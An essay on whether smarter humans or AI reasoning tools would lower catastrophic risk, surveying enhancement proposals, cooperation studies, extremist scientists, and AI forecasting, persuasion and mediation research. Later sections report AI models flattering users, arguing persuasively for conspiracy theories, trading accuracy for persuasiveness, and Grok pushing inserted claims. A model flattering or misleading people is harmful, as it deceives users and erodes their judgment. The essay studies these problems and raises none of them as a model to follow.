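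Methods that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for gene editing in an adult brain is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. But editing tools are hard to deliver to billions of brain cells and can damage their DNA, and many of the genes that matter act in childhood. Scientists also lack large datasets on which changes make adults smarter, and animals can't be tested for philosophical insight. Researchers would have to try each idea on human volunteers and wait months or years for the result before trying again. He therefore expects adult methods to take decades too, unless governments spend on them as they did on the atomic bomb.

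## Whether higher human intelligence would make catastrophe less likely

If governments held back superhuman AI for several decades, biologists might have time to raise some people's intelligence beyond anyone's today. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop work on the most advanced AI and biologists to take a large number of researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Those researchers would then spend years or decades on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend.

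I. J. Good wanted superintelligence built early. Yudkowsky and Soares also want it eventually, but they want to enhance humans first so that smarter people can work out how to build it safely. Their plan changes who builds superintelligence and when, but doesn't replace it with better people.

### Researchers who know when they are right

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people could solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds clever. In most sciences such mistakes do limited harm because experiments eventually expose them, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might leave nobody alive to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers with enhanced intelligence would notice when they were fooling themselves,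 and would eventually succeed whenever they expected to.

Suppose a tenth of researchers' designs for a safe superintelligence are sound, and the researchers approve 90% of the sound ones. The chance that an approved design is sound then depends on how many unsound designs they also approve.

| Unsound designs wrongly approved | Chance that an approved design is sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 5% | 67% |
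| 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

If enhancement made researchers twice as inventive, so that a fifth of their designs were sound, but they still approved half of the bad ones, an approved design would have only a 31% chance of being sound. The plan therefore depends more on how well researchers criticize their own designs than on how inventive they are.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do so would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer. Enhanced humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so they should start with ordinary human motives. A reader of *New cause area* replied that people should fear "unaligned" humans too, because emotion and tribal loyalty drive them. The reader wanted any research on intelligence to be accompanied by research on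 moral enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an enhanced group might try to seize power, so they would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives.

Very few people want to kill everyone, which offers some protection. But John von Neumann, a standard example of genius, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as asking why America should not bomb the Russians today if it was going to bomb them tomorrow. He reportedly thought nuclear war was certain, but it has not happened so far. One man's opinions prove little about intelligence in general, but they show that a brilliant, well-meaning person can recommend a catastrophe because he is too sure of a forecast.

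Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain. They offer it as the most promising of several options that don't rely on AI, and want governments to invest in others as well. They also say it can't work during an AI race, because even if AI helped biologists produce enhanced researchers quickly, those researchers couldn't find a safe design within six years, before the rest of the industry could build an unsafe one. People who dislike human enhancement can therefore still join them in calling for a halt. The halt would provide all the protection for the first few decades.

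### Arguments for making people cleverer

Benson-Tilsen begins his defense of human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* with the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised in 2006. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

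Persson and Savulescu, who suspect that recent technological progress has been bad on balance, could reject the first step, because a less intelligent species might never have built nuclear weapons. Benson-Tilsen raises another objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects arguments against his own position, many of which he does not believe. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid rise or fall in intelligence might disrupt them. The present level could then be the safest for now, even if it is not the best possible.

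He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. A pile of nuclear material that melts down is easier to build than a power station. Extra intelligence should therefore help people trying to do good more than people trying to destroy. Persson and Savulescu also start from the fact that it is easier to harm than to benefit, but they conclude that greater intelligence is dangerous because it spreads the means of harm.

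Both conclusions can be right at different times. Suppose a biologist needs an IQ of 130 to make a devastating virus and 160 to invent a defence against all such viruses. If everyone gained 15 points, about 7 times as many people could make the virus and about 43 times as many could invent the defence. Once someone had invented the defence and governments had supplied it to everyone, the extra attackers would no longer matter. Until then, the danger would be about 7 times as great, unless people also became about a seventh as willing to attack.

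Even if human intelligence stayed the same, the number of possible attackers might grow, because technology makes difficult things easier. Yudkowsky once joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. At that rate, technology would add as many attackers in 22.5 years as a 15-point rise in everyone's IQ, without adding any defenders.

Benson-Tilsen's third argument is that greater intelligence would make society richer and give it more resources and attention to spare. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to gamble on AI to do it. Governments could spend more on monitoring dangerous research, and people who felt secure might care more about the distant future. He also suspects that unhappy schooling pushes some gifted children into AI research, though he says the share could be 4% or 40%.

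The argument from slack is the weakest of the three. AI companies developed in some of the richest places on Earth, and wealth paid for their computers. Wealth has so far made people more able to build superhuman machines, and there is little sign that it has reduced their desire to do so.

### Who would employ the geniuses

In his essay on the other side, Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into scaling up known methods in huge data centres and more theoretical work that looks for new ones. Theoretical work depends heavily on difficult ideas, so he expects higher intelligence to speed it up more than scaling. It is also harder to regulate, because a theorist may need only an ordinary computer. Companies that run data centres would also gain, because they offer money and status and might recruit enhanced people more effectively than anyone else. Talented young people already join them despite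 many public warnings about AI.

Regulation would probably benefit less from higher intelligence. Officials have to explain the danger, negotiate and win votes, which takes time and patience as well as good ideas, and most voters and politicians would not be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares the contest between regulators and those evading them to tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can fail fairly suddenly once evaders get far enough ahead.

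This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. A halt is easiest to enforce while advanced AI needs data centres that inspectors can find. If enhanced theorists discovered how to build a superintelligence with much less computing power, the halt that gave them time to work would become harder to enforce. The plan therefore needs the theorists to keep some discoveries secret, or at least to agree not to use them.

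Scientists have sometimes continued a dangerous project after the original reason for it disappeared. Many of the best physicists alive joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Others campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons, but mostly once the bomb was nearly finished or after the war.

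Benson-Tilsen replies that sufficiently clever AI researchers would see that they were building something likely to kill them. He adds that if a great many people obviously more intelligent than today's researchers also called the work too dangerous, others would find it hard to feel confident about continuing. He concedes that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more vivid to them.

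A reader of the second essay was unconvinced, because millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the danger from AI, although the arguments are now well known. The reader concluded that judgment about what matters most has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Another commenter suggested that such judgment requires both high intelligence and other, rarer traits. If so, raising intelligence would greatly help people who have those traits, but would make everyone else more capable without making them wiser. Some people with high IQs may also have considered the arguments about AI and found them unconvincing, so the fact that few work on the problem is not clear evidence of poor judgment.

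### Bostrom on the order of enhancement and AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether humanity should prefer a short time to prepare with smarter people or a longer time with people like us. He thinks it depends on how people would learn to deal with the danger. Suppose scientists will one day invent a weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. The best preparation might be a long period in which countries learn to live in peace, as the members of the European Union did. If greater intelligence brought the weapon sooner but didn't help countries make peace any faster, it would only leave them less time to do so.

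Alignment seems different because it depends more on foresight and theory than on historical experience. Suppose that at today's pace people are 30 years from building a superintelligence and 40 years from knowing how to control it. If enhancement doubled the speed of both AI and safety research, people would build the superintelligence in 15 years but not know how to control it for 20, which is too late. If it doubled the speed of AI research but tripled the speed of safety research, they would know how to control it in a little over 13 years, before it was built. On these figures, enhancement has to multiply the speed of safety research by at least a third more than it multiplies the speed of AI research.

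Bostrom gives two reasons to expect that higher human intelligence would make a catastrophe from superintelligence less likely. AI researchers can make progress by trial and error, while work on controlling AI relies more on exceptional insight. Seeing that control is a problem also takes foresight, so a more intelligent society would be more likely to work on it. He tentatively concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable, at least for reducing the risk from superintelligence.

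Bostrom's first reason is weaker now than it was in 2014. Researchers can run safety experiments on AI systems that already work, and in his 2026 paper he expects them to learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors. The more safety research depends on experiments, the less it differs from other AI research. Experiments would still not settle whether a much more intelligent system would behave the same way, which is the main problem Yudkowsky and Soares need geniuses to solve.

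The size of the enhancement matters too. Benson-Tilsen notes that AI research has plenty of separate experiments for moderately clever people to run, while alignment has fewer, because researchers must first understand why earlier approaches failed. He therefore thinks alignment gains mainly from a larger number of extremely intelligent people, while AI research also gains from people who are only somewhat cleverer than average. If he is right, raising every child's IQ by a few points could help AI research more than alignment, and a much larger gain for fewer people would be the better choice.

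Others doubt that making people smarter would be good overall. According to *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, Luke Muehlhauser expected cognitive enhancement to be harmful and noted that being smarter is not the same as being more rational. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* lists cognitive enhancement, along with education and faster technology, among changes that might be good or bad.

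Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) suggests that smarter people could also respond better to dangers other than AI, such as supervolcanoes, infectious diseases and climate change, and might notice dangers that nobody today can understand. In an interview reproduced in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, Bostrom compared present progress to a billion monkeys hammering at typewriters, and thought smarter people might foresee and avoid more hazards. This is plausible for volcanoes and asteroids, which don't become more dangerous when people understand them. Research on viruses is riskier, because learning how a disease might spread can also help someone spread it.

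### Cooperation among more intelligent groups

John Harris thinks that clear thinking is itself a moral improvement and makes drugs to make people more moral unnecessary. If he is right, more intelligent people should treat one another better even when nobody has tried to change their motives.

Economists have tested part of this idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at a British university a reasoning test, then brought the higher and lower scorers back to play in separate groups. The students did not know how they had been divided. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

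After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. A player who defected at once gained two extra points in the first round, but could expect only 125 in total if the partner then defected for the rest of the game.

Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end of the 45-minute session, after many games with different partners, cooperation had risen to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group, but was only about 40% in the other. Proto and colleagues attributed much of the gap to small lapses after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Members of the lower-scoring group were more likely to defect at that point for the immediate gain, and their partners then retaliated.

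Greater kindness does not explain the result. The two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the chance of another round was only 50%, the higher scorers generally cooperated no more than the others. When the researchers grouped students by agreeableness, the more agreeable students cooperated about ten percentage points more at first, but the difference became small as everyone gained experience. In this game, understanding how to sustain profitable cooperation had a more lasting effect than agreeableness.

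Experiments at many other universities had similar results. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined 36 experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma conducted between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. Universities with higher scores also differ in wealth and culture, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the British experiment. Neither study tested whether raising people's intelligence would make them cooperate more.

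Intelligence may instead reduce cooperation when players meet only once. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports an experiment with this result. But Proto and colleagues cite an earlier trust game in which people with higher IQs gave more money to a stranger, so the evidence on single encounters is mixed.

These experiments are moderately encouraging about trade, arms control and climate agreements, where governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating. They are much less encouraging about a nuclear crisis. The students learned to cooperate by playing many games and losing points when cooperation broke down, but a government that expects a war to destroy its rival may not expect to deal with that rival again. Most leaders and diplomats are also already well educated, so the difference between two groups of students may be a poor guide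 to how a further gain in intelligence would affect them.

Visible differences in intelligence could damage trust. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower intelligence. In another game, players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player, and the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. A group with IQs near 205 might therefore have worse relations with everyone else than the earlier experiments suggest.

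### Clever defences of one's own side

Cooperation also depends on people being able to admit they are wrong. In the 1980s the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments about public questions. Those with higher IQs produced more arguments for their own side, but hardly any more for the other side.

In 2013 Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. A rash had improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream and in 107 of the 128 who did not. The patients who used the cream did worse, because 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, even though 223 was the largest number in the table. People who were good with numbers got this right more often.

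Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and this time politics affected the answers. People with weak numerical skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fit their politics than when it conflicted with them. Among people with strong skills, the gap was about 45 points. The skilled participants seem to have checked the numbers carefully mainly when the answer that looked right at first conflicted with their politics.

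This famous result may not be reliable. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden repeated the experiment and found no clear evidence that the bias grows with numerical skill. There is better support for the more cautious conclusion that how strongly people favour their own side has very little to do with their intelligence. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found this in a 2013 review of the research.

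This is a difficulty for Harris. More intelligent people may hold fewer false beliefs about matters in which they have no stake, but hostility between nations and religions usually concerns matters in which people do have a stake. If both sides in a dispute became more intelligent, each might produce better arguments for its own position.

This evidence is also the most relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which needs researchers who approve very few unsound designs, even when they have spent years on a design and staked their reputations on it. Nothing in these studies suggests that a higher IQ alone would produce such researchers. Even people with excellent judgment can judge poorly in a new field, as the superforecasters did when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people far more intelligent than Einstein might be able to see their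 own biases. That is possible, but no such people exist yet to study. A project that followed their plan would do well to test candidates directly for self-criticism and to pay other researchers to find faults in their work.

### Engineers, extremists and the scientists of Aum Shinrikyo

In a 2012 study of about 700,000 Swedish men, Thomas Frisell and colleagues found that those with low scores on military intelligence tests were much more likely to be convicted of a violent crime. If the connection is causal, greater intelligence might reduce violent crime. But this might do little to prevent a catastrophe, because few people who commit ordinary assaults could plan an attack on civilization.

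Organized political violence attracts a different group. For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographies of several hundred violent Islamist extremists from Muslim countries. Of the 207 whose university subject they could identify, 93 had studied engineering. In an earlier paper, they calculated that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists with degrees as among university students in those countries.

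Gambetta and Hertog found little support for the obvious explanation, that terrorist groups recruit engineers to make bombs, since the engineers did many other jobs in their groups. They suggest that many of the engineers had earned a demanding degree and then found no suitable career. They also think engineering attracts more people who dislike ambiguity and want a clear social order. Engineers were also common in violent groups on the far right but rare on the far left.

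This research compares subjects of study, not levels of intelligence, so it doesn't show that clever people are more violent. Nearly all engineers are harmless. But the research is evidence against the idea that technical ability and long education make people immune to violent ideas. It also suggests that a society could create a new danger if it produced many gifted people and gave them nothing worthwhile to do.

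The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer to the kind of attack that could threaten civilization. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, ran its scientific work. Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, made the nerve gas sarin, and Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, worked on biological weapons. In March 1995, five members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Three of the five had studied physics and a fourth was a heart surgeon. Such people could foresee what the gas would do. Their intelligence did not stop them from believing their leader's teaching that the world was about to end, and the cult's scientists used theirs to make weapons he could not have made himself.

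Lack of skill limited the harm Aum Shinrikyo did. Its sarin was impure, and the attackers spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. In 1993 the cult had sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a strain found in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. A more gifted biologist might have produced something far deadlier. Even six or seven such cases would be too few to show how often gifted people join murderous groups, but if a million people were able to destroy the world, one of them joining such a group each year would be enough for catastrophe.

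Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid much of this danger at first by enhancing only carefully chosen people. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody could restrict the methods for long, and that it would be wrong to try. If he is right, the gains in intelligence would eventually reach future people like Endo as well as the researchers meant to protect everyone from them.

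## AI systems that help people reason and agree

A person with pencil and paper can do sums that almost nobody could do in their head, without any change to their genes. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) wanted computers to give people similar help with the problems diplomats, scientists and executives face. He wrote that these problems were becoming more urgent and more global, and that their complexity was growing faster than population or economic output.

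Ashby had a similar worry six years earlier and proposed a machine that would search for answers by itself. Engelbart wanted to keep a person in charge of the search. He thought a lack of intelligence probably wasn't what held people back, because they rely so heavily on things outside their own heads. He named physical tools, language, methods of working, and the training people need to use them.

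Engelbart's main example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect decides where everything goes. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, so the architect can change the design before anyone builds it. Engelbart wanted to make such tools for computer programmers first, because they could use them to build better tools for everyone else. Good's intelligence explosion works in much the same way, except that machines make the improvements.

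Architects now have nearly all of this equipment, and it hasn't clearly made humanity safer. Computers helped scientists develop Covid vaccines within a year, but also helped companies build the AI systems many people now fear.

Vinge called Engelbart's approach intelligence amplification and thought it "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building decision aids that take guidance from their users instead of just giving them answers. He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give humanity more options. Amplified individuals could form a "sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by humanity's long evolutionary history of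 deadly competition.

The futurist Jamais Cascio was more hopeful. In a 2009 article in *The Atlantic*, he argued that people get smarter in response to danger. *The future of humanity* (2009) quotes his account of how humans lived through two million years of violent climate change, including the eruption of Mount Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. In a passage that appears in io9's *Google Is Making Us Smarter*, he wrote that if the coming decades are equally bad, we can survive as before, "by getting smarter", and that this time we can make ourselves smarter with computers and biotechnology.

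The history is not very reassuring. Natural selection took thousands of generations and worked through the deaths of less fortunate people, and only the survivors' descendants are here to learn from it. Archaeologists have also found that people in South Africa did well throughout the Toba eruption, so it may not have been as severe a test as Cascio supposed. AI systems can now prove famous theorems, write software and forecast elections, so they are no longer as narrow as he expected. He thought a stand-alone artificial mind would be "more a tool of narrow utility than something especially apocalyptic", according to Foresight Institute's *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic*.

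### Building the helpful tools first

The current version of the proposal comes mainly from Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends using AI that falls short of superintelligence to prepare for more dangerous systems. It covers tools that help people anticipate developments and reach agreements, and tools that address particular dangers, for example by monitoring for new diseases or automating AI safety research.

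The argument for speeding up helpful AI tools depends on whether they would arrive before the dangers they address. Suppose AI that can design a plague will arrive in two years, and AI that can detect one early enough to contain it will arrive six months later. Speeding up the detector by eight months would make it arrive first. Forethought thinks companies will eventually build most of the useful tools anyway, so extra effort may gain only months, but months could matter while AI is improving quickly. A single group can speed up a helpful tool without anyone's permission, while delaying a harmful one may require everyone's consent. Forethought suggests that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on this work now.

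Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes some of the tools. One would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Another would show how often a politician or company had been right about a subject. A "guardian angel" would warn people before they did something they might regret, and a neutral negotiating program would look for a deal using information that each side wanted to keep from the other.

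This approach has a large advantage over schooling and embryo selection, because today's leaders could use the tools without waiting for a new generation to grow up. But the proposed tools are only sketches, and the best evidence about whether they would work comes from experiments with simpler ones.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that made no forecasts.

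The good assistant reduced people's errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately bad one reduced them by 28%, even though its forecast of the number of migrants was almost six times the true figure. When the researchers left out one unusual question, about Bitcoin, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People who know nothing about a subject can guess wildly, so even a poor adviser may help by suggesting a number of roughly the right size. The result is weaker evidence about whether an assistant would help a foreign minister who already knows the subject well.

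If everyone consults the same adviser, a group may also lose the advantage of having many members. Separate people's mistakes partly cancel out when someone averages their forecasts, but shared mistakes don't. If each of *n* people has a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If a hundred people make independent estimates with a typical error of 10, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 1. If an AI cuts each person's error to 7.5 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.25, the error of the average rises to about 3.8, nearly four times what it was, even though each person is more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of this harm in their experiment, but *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another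 study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate and the crowd less accurate.

How people use an assistant may matter more than whether they have one. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot study in which people forecast real events that others were betting money on. Each forecaster's score measures error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 25.

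| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| The betting market | – | 3.5 |

Those who sought confirmation did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The nine who did best scored higher than the other AI users on intelligence tests, but they stood out much more for curiosity, intellectual humility and willingness to consider other points of view. Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, so the study doesn't show that teaching someone the better method would make them equally accurate. But if the pattern holds in larger studies, an assistant would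 most help people who already question themselves.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

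Another objection is that forecasters see the current market price when they answer the market questions, so anyone could do fairly well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by comparing ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in a live contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap could easily be chance, but four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

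AI can forecast about as well as the best humans, and much faster. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who had dismissed AI forecasting a year earlier, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Governments could request forecasts for hundreds of possible policies instead of one or two. De Neufville thinks they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it, because a probability alone is rarely enough to decide what to do.

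All these contests use questions that are answered within months. If a forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 0.1% a year, decades of peace would do little to show whether that estimate is right or ten times too low. The superforecasters' mistake about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad shows that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to new kinds of events. AI forecasters are more likely to help with questions about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a rival's troop movements are an exercise, than with estimating the chance of the catastrophe.

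### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

False beliefs can be dangerous when they concern enemies, and people who hold them often resist correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they offered evidence that was too general. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and say what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to those reasons over several rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it.

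In experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, talking with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a hundred-point scale. Their belief was still lower two months later, and their belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

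Later experiments support the result. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the method still worked when people knew the AI was trying to persuade them, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Larger changes of mind were associated with factual arguments, not with friendliness or storytelling. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that AI could counter rumours even just after a crisis, such as the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, when little evidence against them had been published.

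This is better than most attempts to change minds, and it partly answers the worry that clever people only become better at defending their own side. But the AI can argue for either side. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that was randomly told to argue for or against it. The AI raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated it more favourably when it argued for the theory. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead, and a second conversation corrected the false beliefs. Both remedies depend on whether the people who control the AI want to use them.

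In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the models were most persuasive on political questions when they packed their replies with factual claims. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A campaign that cared only about winning would therefore have a reason to choose a more persuasive model even if it was less accurate.

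These systems would probably have little direct effect on would-be mass murderers. Even if conversations with AI persuaded a quarter of them to give up, that would fall far short of the thousandfold reduction that humanity might need. Members of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo would also have to agree to the conversation, and their leader could give them an AI that argued for his prophecies.

### A machine that drafts agreements

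In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments testing whether AI could help groups agree. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions to choose one. The members then criticized the chosen statement, and the AI revised it.

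People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so they were fairly easy to outperform. The system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

Local governments have begun to try related tools. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for its future, and AI from Google's Jigsaw unit summarized the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas each had the support of at least 80% of those voting. This was not a controlled experiment, and people agree more easily about parks and roads than about borders. People may also refuse to take part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people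 were less willing to join a public discussion if AI helped run it.

Governments on the brink of war may miss a deal that both would accept because neither wants to reveal its position first. Suppose one would accept any limit of up to 1,000 missiles on each side, and its rival would accept any limit of at least 800. A program that both trusted could report that a deal was possible without disclosing either number. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes confidential intermediaries of this kind.

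But each side has a reason to lie to the program to get a better deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if buyer and seller can both lie about what the goods are worth to them and no outsider adds money. A smarter mediator would face the same limit, but it could still find many deals that tired diplomats would miss. It can do nothing if the rival insists on at least 1,200 missiles.

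### Skills people stop practising

A tool can improve someone's work while leaving the person less able to do it alone. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

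Experienced professionals may also lose skill when they rely on AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, and the patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not explain the whole fall.

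In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with AI help. The AI group averaged about 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the AI to explain things generally did better than those who let it write the code.

People can lose a skill to technology and still be safer. Few people can navigate by the stars, but satellites have made ships safer. The loss matters when people are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers in 2025 and found that those who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work. Similarly, an officer who has seen a warning system be right for twenty years may be less prepared to doubt it when it is wrong.

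### Tools that disagree with their users

The proposal depends on people using AI to find their own mistakes, but many may prefer an AI that agrees with them. Ming's study included a "Socratic" assistant, which asked questions and refused to give answers. About 30% of its users reasoned with it in the most productive way, compared with 21% of those who had an ordinary model, but its users rated their satisfaction between 1 and 2 on a ten-point scale.

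AI companies have a commercial incentive to build models that flatter users. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering. Companies can make their models less flattering, but they lose some of their customers' approval when they do.

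A commenter on a Forethought article thought most of the difficulty might be getting people to want accurate beliefs, since people who feel threatened often look for loyalty instead. This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to prevent wars, because leaders need it most when they are frightened and surrounded by advisers who compete to sound tough. Governments could make its use routine, for instance by requiring a written case against any military plan before a leader approves it, but they can't make the leader read that case with an open mind.

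### Who controls the tools

Vinge wrote in 1993 that software for running meetings would, in a political setting, "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". An AI mediator has the same weakness, because whoever trains it can decide which objections it treats as reasonable. A slight bias repeated in millions of conversations could be hard for any one user to notice.

Some interference has been clumsy enough to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". American and Chinese leaders would have little reason to trust each other's AI systems to mediate a dispute over Taiwan.

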